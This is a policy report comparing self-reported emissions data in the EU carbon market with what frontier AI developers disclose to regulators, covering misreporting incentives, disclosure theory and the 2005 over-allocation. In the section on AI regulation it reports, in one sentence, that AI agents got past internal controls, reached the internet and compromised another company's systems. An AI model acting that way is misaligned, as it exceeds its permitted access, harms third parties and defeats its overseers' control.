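# Self-reported data in the regulation of frontier AI developers, and what carbon markets show about it

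## What regulators of carbon emissions and frontier AI have to ask companies

Self-reported data are figures that a company measures or estimates itself and gives to its regulator. Governments that regulate frontier AI (the most capable current AI models) depend on such data for most of what they know about how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and what has gone wrong with it. Governments that set up carbon markets to limit emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) at first depended on companies in much the same way. When the European Union prepared the first large carbon market in 2004, officials needed emissions figures for thousands of factories and power stations, and in most countries they had to get them from the owners.

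### A cement works in 2004, AI developers in 2026

The Platin works near Drogheda, Ireland, was the largest of Cement Roadstone Holdings' four cement plants. In 2004 Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide how much CO2 Platin could emit free of charge once the European carbon market opened on 1 January 2005. The government had already decided to give industry free permits equal to its current emissions, The Irish Times reported in *ESB to benefit most from CO2 emissions plan*, so the agency had to know Platin's current emissions. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), the Irish plan relied mainly on emissions in 2002 and 2003. Such figures come from a plant's own records, chiefly of the fuel it burned and the limestone that went through its kilns.

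The Platin cement plant emitted nearly 1.3 million tonnes of CO2 a year, according to The Irish Times' *Irish Cement gets right to emit more CO2*. Cement makers disputed the limits the Irish EPA drew up, and their trade association complained of an "unfair and inaccurate analysis" and warned of production cuts, as Hennessy reported in *Cement plants complain of EPA's 'unfair' emission limits*. After a round of submissions, the agency raised Platin's allocation by 33,000 tonnes and cut the rival Quinn group's by 27,000 tonnes a year, without raising the national total. The penalty for a missing permit was €40 a tonne, so 33,000 tonnes could be worth up to €1.3 million in a year when the plant ran short. The agency did verify the 2003 data while preparing the first plan, as it recorded in *Ireland's Draft National Allocation Plan 2008* (2006).

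AI developers now face similar requests. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. They went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language analysis *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

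Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office put additional questions to companies whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than a set amount of compute falls into this legal category. Mätzler adds that the office expected providers to have checked the category's criteria themselves. So the developer is the first to answer, from its own training records, whether its model has crossed the legal threshold, and the answer decides which duties it has.

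### What a company knows, does and has never measured

Information asymmetry arises when a regulated company knows something the regulator needs to know and cannot easily observe. Economists usually distinguish hidden information, which is a fact the company already has, such as last year's fuel purchases or a model's test score, from hidden action, which is something the company does out of sight. People often also use the term when the company has never taken the measurement. Strictly, that is not an asymmetry, since neither side knows the answer, but usually only the company can take the measurement.

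Companies often have commercial reasons to withhold information. In March 2004, a significant proportion of British power generators told the government that their past emissions were commercially confidential, and officials would not publish the figures they held before consulting the generators, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Power station emissions*. In AI, even the regulator may get only a summary. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California's law requires developers to file confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data.

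Hidden action is harder to deal with, because there may be no document to demand. Kwon and Casper's main example is internal deployment, where a company uses a model itself before, or instead of, selling it. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these versions access the company's code and launch training runs. Internal use leaves none of the traces that a public product leaves in user reports, press coverage and outside research, so regulators cannot reliably find out which systems exist or what they do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

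Germany is the best example of a missing measurement. It wanted to hand out permits according to 1990 emissions, which would have matched the Kyoto climate treaty and rewarded firms that had cut early. *The Allocation of European Union Allowances* (Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman, 2006) reports that nobody had plant-level figures for 1990, and by 2003 nobody could reliably reconstruct them. Similarly, an AI developer that has never tested whether its model can help with a cyberattack has no result to disclose, however honest it is.

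These cases call for different remedies. A regulator with the legal power to demand documents can get facts that a company has but would rather keep to itself. To detect hidden actions, the regulator needs inspectors, monitoring or company staff who are free to speak up. If a quantity hasn't been measured, it needs a rule that makes the company measure it by a specified method, and that method takes a long time to write. Buchner and colleagues found that in 2004 most European governments lacked even the legal authority to collect the data. With the deadline close, they relied heavily on what industry sent in voluntarily.

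### How cap-and-trade works

An emissions trading system, or cap-and-trade system, puts a cap on the total emissions of a group of companies. *The Carbon Market Challenge*, by Betz, Michaelowa and colleagues, describes the standard design. The regulator sets the cap and divides it into allowances, each of which permits the emission of one tonne of CO2. It gives the allowances away, auctions them, or does both. At the end of each period, usually a year, every company must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted. Companies may buy and sell allowances in the meantime.

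Two hypothetical plants, North and South, each emitted 100,000 tonnes a year before the scheme, and this past level is their baseline. The regulator wants a 10% cut, so it sets the cap at 180,000 tonnes and gives each plant 90,000 free allowances, in proportion to its baseline. North can cut emissions for €10 a tonne. South's equipment is harder to change, so its cuts cost €35 a tonne.

| | North | South | Total |
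|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (tonnes) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Free allocation (allowances) | 90,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Emissions with trading (tonnes) | 80,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 |
| Allowances sold or bought | sells 10,000 | buys 10,000 | |
| Allowances surrendered | 80,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 |

Without trade, each plant would cut 10,000 tonnes, at a combined cost of €450,000. With trade, North cuts 20,000 tonnes for €200,000 and sells its 10,000 spare allowances to South. If the allowances sell for €20 each, the sale covers North's costs, and South pays €200,000 instead of €350,000. Emissions are 180,000 tonnes either way, but the reduction costs less than half as much with trade.

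This depends on two figures that companies report. One is the year-end emissions figure, which determines how many allowances each plant surrenders. In the European system, an outside firm, the verifier, checks it. Regulators choose whether to require verification, and they can introduce it later. ICAP's *Compare ETS* records that Germany's separate national system made outside verification compulsory only in 2023 and waived its monitoring-plan requirement for 2021 and 2022.

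The other figure is the baseline, which often covers years when nobody was keeping records for this purpose. Suppose North claims past emissions of 120,000 tonnes instead of 100,000, and nobody can check. If the cap stays at 180,000, North's share of the reported total rises from 100/200 to 120/220, so it receives about 98,200 allowances and South gets about 81,800. North gains some €164,000 worth of allowances at South's expense, but the cap on total emissions is unchanged. Buchner and colleagues describe this zero-sum pressure in 2004, when firms worried as much about their competitors' allocations as about their own.

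The result is different if the regulator also sets the cap from reported figures. A cap 10 per cent below a reported 220,000 tonnes is 198,000, which shrinks the planned cut from 20,000 tonnes to 2,000. If South exaggerates by the same amount, the cap rises to 216,000, more than the two plants together ever emitted, so neither has to cut anything and allowances are worth nothing.

Real allocation formulas were almost as simple. In its 2006 draft allocation plan for 2008 to 2012, the Irish EPA proposed dividing each sector's allowances among its plants in proportion to their past emissions. Cement had about 4.2 million allowances a year against 3.9 million tonnes of past emissions, so a cement plant would receive roughly 1.08 allowances a year for every tonne on its record, for five years.

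The scheme's scale and timetable made checking difficult. Morley (2004), then Britain's environment minister, told Parliament that it would cover up to 10,000 installations across the EU, about 1,500 of them British. Governments had to publish and notify their first national plans by 31 March 2004, under the European Commission's *Guidance to assist Member States in the implementation of the criteria* (2005).

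### What governments ask of AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Regulators want three kinds of data from these companies. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and regulators use it mainly to decide which models the rules cover. Capability data are results from tests of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping to make a biological weapon. Incident reports describe what has gone wrong. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Merken and Scarcella (2026) trace the current debate in Congress over stronger controls to that disclosure in *Do AI companies have to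 disclose dangerous incidents?*

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has become the American template. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law is the least clear of these, but according to Huxiu's analysis it applies to the development of models as well as their release. The table shows which figures each set of rules requires in December 2026.

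| Rules | Dates | Companies in scope | Compute | Capability | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Code published July 2025; duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for "systemic risk" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Only to decide who is in scope | Yes, as summaries | Yes |
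| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Frontier developers, within New York; they must register | Only to decide who is in scope | Yes, as summaries | Yes |
| Illinois | In the wake of SB 53 | Frontier developers, including at the development stage | Broadly as California | Broadly as California | Broadly as California |
| United States, federal | No dedicated law | None | No | No | Only under general rules, such as securities law |

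Merken and Scarcella note that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, counted three major federal AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and none had become law.

The scope of the European rules is less settled than the table suggests. Huxiu's analysis reads the Act as applying its main duties once a model is on the market, and as excluding models still in research and development. On that reading, those duties might not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were in internal testing at the time. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. Kwon and Casper also read the Act as covering some internal systems, with a narrow exception for those a company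 builds and uses solely for scientific research. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach itself was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

### Why carbon makes a useful comparison

Governments have only begun to check what AI developers tell them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In the United States there is disagreement about how much checking the state laws allow. Ziosi's report describes California's SB 53 as a bargain in which companies disclose information and government bodies have the power to verify it. Kwon and Casper, working from the text in January 2026, found no independent verification mechanism in California's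 law or New York's. These descriptions could both be right if government bodies have the legal power to verify but not yet the means, and Ziosi's report does call for a stronger evaluation system in California. There is not yet a public set of checked AI figures to compare with the companies' own.

Carbon regulators got verified emissions for each installation after the first year of trading. The Commission released them on 15 May 2006, shortly after the price of allowances had collapsed. Buchner and Ellerman (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, found that 2005 emissions were about 4% below the allowances that governments had handed out. With a second year of data, Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, put the gap at about 3%.

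Part of that gap comes from emissions cuts that some companies made because allowances cost money, so it doesn't directly measure exaggeration. The two economists' main task was to separate those cuts from allowances that governments should never have issued. A company can also submit a wrong figure honestly. For some plants, the figures companies submitted for the allocation differed from earlier government records by as much as 20%, yet Buchner and colleagues thought that firms had cooperated "fully and in good faith". They also noted that firms had a reason to cooperate, because a plant that sent no data would have received no free allowances.

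## Why a company's own figure tends to be wrong, and in which direction

A plant that emitted 100,000 tonnes of CO2 last year can report that figure or a smaller one. If it reports less, it surrenders fewer allowances and keeps the value of those it saves, unless someone catches it.

### When shading the figure pays

Let T be the true value and R the reported value, so that the company hides m = T − R tonnes. Each hidden tonne brings it a gain g. With probability p the regulator detects the misreport, and the company then loses the gain and pays a penalty f on each hidden tonne. Its expected profit per hidden tonne is

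(1 − p) × g − p × f

which is above zero as long as p is smaller than g / (g + f).

Suppose an allowance costs €20 (g) and the penalty for a missing one is €40 (f), as it was in the early years of the European market. Hiding emissions is then profitable on average if the chance of detection is below 20/60, or one in three. The table shows the expected profit from hiding 10,000 tonnes.

| Chance of detection | Penalty €40 a tonne | Penalty €100 a tonne | Penalty €400 a tonne |
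|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +€170,000 | +€140,000 | −€10,000 |
| 20% | +€80,000 | −€40,000 | −€640,000 |
| 50% | −€100,000 | −€400,000 | −€1,900,000 |

The less often a regulator detects misreports, the higher the penalty it needs. To make honest reporting more profitable on average, it must set the penalty f above €80 a tonne if it detects 20% of misreports, €380 if it detects 5% and €1,980 if it detects 1%. If it detects none, no penalty is large enough. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the same result for operators who tell an insurer which AI model they run, where no finite penalty deters a profitable misreport that can't be detected. Misreports about AI models that a developer uses only in-house are close to undetectable.

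*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns AI agents that justify their proposals to an auditor, derives a similar condition and adds the cost of preparing the report. Doctoring fuel invoices or test logs takes work, and that work lowers the profit from lying. (The inequality printed in the paper has this cost with the wrong sign. The payoffs it starts from give the version here.)

The simple formula implies that if hiding one tonne is profitable, so is hiding all of them, because it leaves out the fact that a larger gap is easier to notice. Suppose that every 1,000 hidden tonnes add two percentage points to the chance of detection. With the €40 penalty, the company does best by hiding about 8,300 tonnes, for an expected profit of about €83,000. A €100 penalty halves the hidden amount and a €400 penalty cuts it to about 1,200 tonnes, but neither brings it to zero. So a plant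 that emits 100,000 tonnes and misreports is more likely to report 92,000 than 50,000.

Legal thresholds work differently, because a company gains from under-reporting only if its reported figure falls below the threshold. Take a hypothetical rule that imposes duties costing €5 million on anyone who trains a model with more than 100 units of compute. A developer that used 104 units can escape the duties by omitting about 4% of its compute, whereas one that used 300 units has to hide two thirds, so the companies to worry about are those just above the threshold. If the developer's turnover is €1 billion, the European Commission's maximum fine of 3% is €30 million. Assuming a developer that is caught pays both the fine and the duties, hiding the excess pays on average when the chance of detection is below 5/35, or about 14%.

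### The use of a figure decides the direction of the error

In 2004, a cement works that wanted a large free allocation of allowances benefited from reporting high past emissions. A year later, it had to surrender an allowance for each tonne it emitted, so it benefited from reporting low current emissions.

| Figure | What it decides | Error that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | Free allocation | Overstatement |
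| Year-end emissions | Allowances to surrender | Understatement |
| Cost of cutting pollution | The rate of a pollution charge | Understatement |
| Cost of cutting pollution | The number of pollution licences | Overstatement |
| Training compute just above a threshold | Whether legal duties apply | Understatement |
| Capability, as told to customers and investors | Sales and the company's value | Overstatement |
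| Dangerous capability, as told to regulators | Safety duties and restrictions | Understatement |
| Incidents | Investigations, fines and reputation | Understatement |

Carbon regulators encountered overstatement in Europe's inflated baselines of 2005 to 2007. The AI rows describe incentives, which developers may resist and which aren't always clear. A developer might exaggerate a danger to attract attention or to encourage rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. Customers and regulators also look at different tests, so a developer can give customers its best coding scores and give regulators the results of a half-hearted test of help with biological weapons without contradicting itself.

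When regulators use one figure for two purposes, the incentives to misreport may offset each other. A plant's year-end emissions can determine how many allowances it must surrender now and, through its baseline, how many it receives later. Under the Irish draft plan for 2008 to 2012, each tonne in a cement plant's baseline would have brought it about 5.4 allowances over the five years. If the baseline had been a single year's emissions, hiding a tonne that year would have saved the plant one allowance and lost it 5.4. If the baseline had been a five-year average, hiding a tonne in one of those years would have lost it only 1.08, so the plant would have had almost no reason to misreport in either direction.

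### Kwerel's scheme for true pollution costs

In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel showed how a regulator could set up such a balance on purpose. He studied pollution control, where a regulator needs to know what it costs companies to cut pollution in order to choose a sensible limit or charge. Companies facing a charge understate this cost so that a low charge looks sufficient, while companies that need licences overstate it so that the regulator issues more. The economists Caffera and Stranlund describe both incentives as unbounded in Kwerel's analysis, meaning that a company never does worse by distorting its report further.

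Kwerel's solution was to combine the two instruments. The regulator issues a fixed number of transferable licences and pays a subsidy for each licence a company holds beyond its emissions (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1980, *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*). It calculates both the number of licences and the subsidy from the companies' own cost reports.

Suppose that when an industry emits X thousand tonnes, cutting one more tonne costs it €(60 − X), and that the last tonne does €(X/2) of damage. These are equal at 40,000 tonnes, where both are €20. The companies could instead report a cost of €(45 − X) or €(75 − X). A regulator who believed them would aim for 30,000 or 50,000 tonnes, and would set its charge or subsidy at the damage done there, €15 or €25. If companies have to buy their licences, emitting one more tonne costs them:

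| Reported cost | Licences issued | Charge only | Licences only | Licences and subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated | 30,000 | €15 | €30 | €30 |
| True | 40,000 | €20 | €20 | €20 |
| Overstated | 50,000 | €25 | €10 | €25 |

In the combined scheme nobody sells a licence for less than the subsidy, so the price is the higher of the figures in the other two columns. Understating costs makes licences scarce and overstating them raises the subsidy, so either way companies pay more than if they had told the truth.

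Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the scheme needs a competitive market in licences, which requires many companies. It also becomes cumbersome or unworkable if one company's pollution does more harm than another's. And telling the truth is a company's best choice only if it expects the others to do the same. They propose an alternative in which each company pays a tax equal to the total damage plus everyone else's costs, plus or minus an amount it can't influence. Its own interest then coincides with society's, and telling the truth is its best choice whatever the others report.

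Kwerel's scheme suits carbon dioxide, since a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. It doesn't suit frontier AI, because only a few companies train the most capable models and their risks aren't interchangeable. Dasgupta and colleagues also assume that the regulator can monitor emissions at no cost. So these schemes get a company to reveal its costs, but they don't help when its emissions figure is false.

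A cruder method is to hold a company to its own report. *Emissions Charge and Asymmetric Information* (Bulckaen 1997) considers a regulator that lets each company pollute only as much as its reported costs would justify. A company that claims it can cut pollution cheaply must then make the cuts at their real cost, so understating costs further eventually becomes unprofitable. Caffera and Stranlund add the possibility that a company is not inspected. In their model, a company always understates its costs somewhat, even under strict enforcement, and more when enforcement is weak. An AI regulator could apply the same idea to capability. A developer that reports its model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities should not be able to sell it to security firms as good at finding them.

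### What truthful answers cost the regulator

A regulator can often get a true answer only by letting the company profit from giving it. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a monopolist whose costs the regulator cannot see. The optimal policy sets the price and a subsidy according to the cost the firm reports. A low-cost firm can always claim to have high costs, so it will report its true costs only if doing so is at least as profitable as overstating them. Economists call the resulting profit an information rent, because the firm earns it by knowing something the regulator doesn't.

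In the earlier example, a cut costs North €10 a tonne and South €35. Suppose there is no trading, and the regulator asks each plant for its costs, intending to require a cut of 15,000 tonnes from a low-cost plant and 5,000 from a high-cost one. By claiming high costs, North avoids 10,000 tonnes of cuts and saves €100,000. The regulator must therefore offer at least €100,000 to any plant that reports low costs, or North will claim high ones. The offer must also be less than €350,000, the cost to South of the extra 10,000 tonnes, or South will claim low costs too. *Regulation with Information Asymmetry*, a textbook chapter, derives the general form of these two limits.

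The regulator could reduce the rent by making the high-cost option less attractive. If high-cost plants had to cut 8,000 tonnes, North would save only €70,000 by lying. But South would have to cut 3,000 more tonnes, at a cost of €105,000. How far the regulator should go depends on how likely a plant is to be low-cost and how much the regulator minds paying the rent.

Some regulators can't pay companies at all. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) revisits Baron and Myerson's problem without subsidies and gives conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy. AI regulators mostly can't pay developers for honest reports either, although they could offer lighter duties, and a fixed rule for every developer may be close to the best they can do.

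Being candid can also cost a company money in later years. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an "almost universal feature of economic planning". An enterprise that does well this year earns more now but gets a harder target next year. Suppose North finds that it can cut an extra 5,000 tonnes for one year at €10 a tonne and sell the allowances at €20, a profit of €50,000. If the regulator then takes 5,000 free allowances away from North in each of the next three years, North loses €300,000 at the same price, so it does better to forgo the cut and not reveal that it was possible.

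A firm that does well may be set a harder target next time, which gives it a reason to hold back. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) traces this ratchet effect to planners who don't commit in advance to how they will revise a target. In its two-period model, a highly productive firm may limit its output in the first period to look unproductive. The planner may then do best to offer a more generous bonus than a one-period plan would justify, so that the firm reveals its productivity. A promise to leave the target alone would help, but a government often can't bind its successors. AI developers may face a milder version of the problem. If a developer volunteers an unusually thorough safety test, it may find that the regulator expects one every time.

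### Rewarding companies that report themselves

Self-reporting can still be worthwhile despite these problems. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) identify two advantages in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. The authority doesn't have to spend money detecting people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

Suppose the fine for a violation is €1 million and the authority detects 10% of violations. The expected fine is then €100,000. If the authority reduces the fine to €95,000 for anyone who reports a violation before an investigation starts, violators do slightly better by reporting. Deterrence hardly changes, because breaking the rule still costs about €100,000. The authority can then concentrate its inspectors on companies that have reported nothing.

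This works only if the company really faces a 10% chance of being caught. Without inspections, the expected fine for silence is zero, so companies have no reason to confess. The incentive can also fail if confession leads to publicity and lawsuits. If these would cost the company another €300,000, the expected cost of silence is 10% of €1.3 million, or €130,000, while confession costs at least €300,000 even if the authority waives the fine. The authority would then also have to keep the report confidential or limit the company's liability, as some proposed safe harbours for AI incidents would. But if protection goes so far that companies can avoid any penalty by reporting a violation, they have little reason to prevent one.

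### Why silence may not give a company away

Some economists have argued that companies will disclose what they know even if they aren't rewarded for it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100, and who can be vague about the number but can't lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller with 100 apples therefore says so, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to do the same, and so on down until every box is labelled with the true number.

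*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applies the argument to any interested party that tries to influence a decision-maker, such as a regulated firm dealing with its regulator. The regulator assumes that the firm withholds only very unfavourable information, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything. If this were generally true, a government would need only a law against lying. Grossman asks what a duty to disclose would add to such a law.

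The argument seems to fit Europe in 2004, when a plant that stayed silent would have lost its free allowances, but it depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom requires that communication be free and that the decision-maker be able to detect withholding. Grossman assumes that anyone can check a statement afterwards at no cost, which is true of "at least six apples" but not of "we found no serious risk".

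The regulator must also know that the company has the information. Suppose that a safety test can give a model 0, 50 or 100 points, with equal probability, and that only half of developers have run it. Developers who scored 50 or 100 publish. Those who scored 0 stay silent, as do those who never ran the test, whose models would average 50. A sensible regulator would estimate that the silent developers' models average 37.5 points. A developer who scored 0 therefore gains by staying silent, because the regulator can't tell it apart from those who never ran the test. Developers can also avoid an awkward result by not running the test.

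People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which one player could disclose or withhold information and another had to guess it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the informed players predicted this accurately on average.

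Evidence from AI companies also points to under-reporting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies described in their securities filings. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of these, or 9%. Eight companies had previously disclosed the relevant risk for 54% of their incidents, while the other 137 had done so for 17%. Pressure from investors evidently wasn't enough to end these omissions. The study covers types of risk in documents written for investors, so it doesn't show how companies would answer a regulator's direct question.

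An outsider often can't tell why a company hasn't published something. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on 30 indicators, using only what they have published. The companies mostly hadn't promised to publish anything, and some had good reasons not to, such as keeping security details secret. A low score may therefore mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept it without saying so. A regulator can remove this ambiguity by ordering companies to answer and stating in advance what it will assume if they don't.

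### Lies, honest errors and convenient readings

Honest errors, such as a drifting meter or a number copied into the wrong column, should roughly cancel out across many plants, but they stop cancelling if companies check unwelcome figures more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose half of all plants overstate their baseline by 3% and half understate it by 3%. The plants with understated baselines would lose allowances, so they have more reason to check. If they find and correct half of their errors and the other plants correct none, the average baseline ends up 0.75% too high, even though nobody reported a number they believed was false.

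Vague rules let a company skew its figure without lying. Suppose a plant emitted 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000 tonnes in three successive years and must report its emissions in a "representative" year. If it picks the year with 110,000 tonnes, its baseline is 10% above the average, and every number in its report is true. The penalty in the misreporting model doesn't apply, because there is no false statement to detect. Raising the fine to €400 a tonne would therefore change nothing, but requiring a three-year average would solve the problem. AI developers have similar freedom when a law doesn't specify which computations count as training.

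A regulator with independent measurements can learn from the pattern of errors in companies' figures. If the reported figures scatter evenly around the measured ones, the regulator should improve the instruments. If they err mostly in the companies' favour, or cluster just below a threshold, incentives are probably influencing them. But lies, selective checking and convenient readings all produce errors in the same direction, so the regulator needs the records behind the figures to tell whether anyone was dishonest.

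## Inflated baselines in the first phase of the EU carbon market, 2005 to 2007

European governments first got independent measurements of this kind in spring 2006. They could then compare plants' verified emissions for 2005 with the free allowances they had issued, which were based largely on companies' own figures from two years earlier. For the market's first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each of the 25 member states wrote a national allocation plan that set its number of allowances and divided them among its plants.

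### From missing records to free allowances

Governments knew their national CO2 emissions fairly well because they calculated them from statistics on total energy use, but those statistics didn't cover individual plants. According to Buchner and colleagues, only Denmark, which already had a CO2 trading scheme, avoided a serious data problem. The EU had made plant data harder to collect by including combustion plants with a heat input as low as 20 megawatts. In Britain, 80% of the sites accounted for only 6% of emissions. Officials also couldn't check the companies' claims by comparing their sum with the national total, because the scheme covered only 30% to 70% of a country's emissions.

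Germany, the largest emitter, collected its figures in two stages, according to the German Federal Ministry for the Environment's *National Allocation Plan for the Federal Republic of Germany 2005-2007* (2004). First, the federal states went through declarations that plants had filed for 2000 under a pollution law, from which officials could calculate CO2 emissions. Then they asked operators for figures covering 2000 to 2002. Operators answered voluntarily, and the ministry called the resulting figures provisional. Officials could check the answers against the earlier declarations only for 2000.

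Officials in other countries also compared companies' figures with whatever other information they had and tested them for consistency, as Ellerman and Buchner describe. Officials had little time for these checks. A company unsure of a past figure had a reason to choose the higher one, and officials were unlikely to notice unless the error was large.

Governments then decided which past years counted. Most averaged between two and six recent years, but many allowed exceptions (Buchner et al.). Britain let a plant leave out an unrepresentative year. In Denmark and the Czech Republic, a plant could use its latest year if that was higher than the average, and Spain had a similar rule for the latest two years. Hungary negotiated a baseline with each large emitter.

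Suppose a plant emitted 92,000, 96,000, 98,000, 100,000, 102,000 and 112,000 tonnes in six successive years. The average is 100,000 tonnes. Leaving out the lowest year raises the baseline to 101,600, and using only the latest year raises it to 112,000. A plant whose emissions had fallen would keep its average, because the exceptions could only raise a baseline. Total baselines could therefore exceed what the plants had emitted in any normal year, even if every company reported accurately.

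Governments then had to forecast emissions for the country and for each industry, since the allowances were for future years and no government wanted to issue far fewer than its companies were likely to need. Industries argued that their subdivisions would grow at different rates, and Britain started with 14 sectors and ended up with 52. Grubb and Neuhoff, in *Allocation and competitiveness in the EU emissions trading scheme*, give three reasons why such forecasts tend to be too high. Businesses are optimistic about their own growth, they get more allowances if they predict more emissions, and they don't know how cheaply they can cut emissions until they try.

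Even a small forecasting error mattered, because governments planned to cut emissions by only about 1% of the forecast. If a government forecast emissions of 102 million tonnes when they would really have been 100 million, and issued 1% fewer allowances than its forecast, it still issued almost a million too many. But the forecasts also limited companies' claims. Istvan Bart, who contributed to Buchner and colleagues' project, observed that a reasonable forecast for a sector is always lower than the sum of what each company in it would consider safe.

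In some cases companies made the forecasts themselves. Umweltbundesamt's *Emissionshandel* (2006), a report by Germany's environment agency, describes a rule under which 519 existing plants chose to receive allowances according to their expected production instead of their past emissions. The authority multiplied the forecast by a demanding emission rate per unit of product. German lawmakers thought that the forecasts would probably be too high, so they allowed the authority to take back surplus allowances once it knew what a plant had really produced. The European Commission prohibited such corrections in Germany and twelve other countries on the grounds that they interfered with the market and with companies' planning, according to DEHSt's *retroactive adjustments in number of certificates deemed permissible by European law*. (DEHSt is the German emissions trading authority, which is part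 of the environment agency.)

Governments also competed with each other. A more generous allocation in a neighbouring country gave a company a strong argument for more allowances at home, and Grubb and Neuhoff warn of a "race to the bottom" as countries tried to attract new factories with free allowances. All 25 countries kept a reserve for new plants. Kettner, Köppl and colleagues (2007) calculate in *Stringency and Distribution in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* that these reserves came to 102 million allowances a year, or 4.7% of the total.

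The Commission was the main check on governments' plans because it could reject them. It made governments cut 290 million allowances from their plans for the three years, or about 97 million a year. Without these cuts, the surplus in 2005 could have been more than twice as large.

### The first verified emissions

On Tuesday, 25 April 2006, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less in 2005 than their allowances permitted. The price of an allowance fell by about 10%. France and the Walloon region of Belgium then announced similar surpluses, and Spain a smaller shortage than traders had expected. Ellerman and Buchner report that the spot price was €13.35 by Friday, 54% below Monday's €29.20. The price fell to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA (2006), a British institute for environmental managers, and then partly recovered.

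The Commission published emissions figures for more than 9,400 plants on 15 May 2006, but four countries, including Poland, had no working registry yet (Mondo Visione, *EU Emissions Trading Scheme Delivers First Verified Emissions Data For Installations*, 2006). The plants had emitted 1.785 billion tonnes and received allowances for 1.829 billion. An environmental campaigner quoted in *Pollution permits surplus raises questions about EU emissions scheme* (Thomas, 2006) accused governments of having abused the scheme "under pressure from their dirty industries".

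By the end of October, Ellerman and Buchner had data for 23 countries, including an estimate for part of Poland. Governments had issued 2,087.9 million allowances for 2005, and plants had emitted 2,006.6 million tonnes. The surplus was 81.3 million allowances, or 3.9%. It was about 8% counting a year's share of the allowances that governments were still holding back for new plants, auctions and other purposes.

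Traders had known the number of allowances since mid-2005, so the surprise was in the emissions. Each company knew its own emissions, but nobody could calculate the total. Grubb and Neuhoff note that in spring 2006 a leading provider of market intelligence was still publishing estimates for 2005 that turned out to be completely wrong.

The surplus was very uneven, as Ellerman and Buchner's figures for some of the countries show:

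| Country | Emissions, 2005 (million tonnes) | Allowances, 2005 (millions) | Surplus or shortage (millions) | As a share of allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 242.5 | 206.0 | −36.4 | −17.7% |
| Spain | 182.9 | 172.1 | −10.8 | −6.3% |
| Italy | 225.3 | 215.8 | −9.5 | −4.4% |
| Germany | 474.0 | 495.0 | +20.9 | +4.2% |
| France | 131.3 | 150.4 | +19.1 | +12.7% |
| Poland | 205.4 | 235.6 | +30.1 | +12.8% |
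| Lithuania | 6.6 | 13.5 | +6.9 | +51.1% |

Industries differed in a similar way. Kettner and colleagues, using slightly later data, found that power and heat plants were short of allowances by 3.3%, while iron and steel had a surplus of 19.0%, pulp and paper 19.5%, cement and lime 7.3%, and refineries 6.6%.

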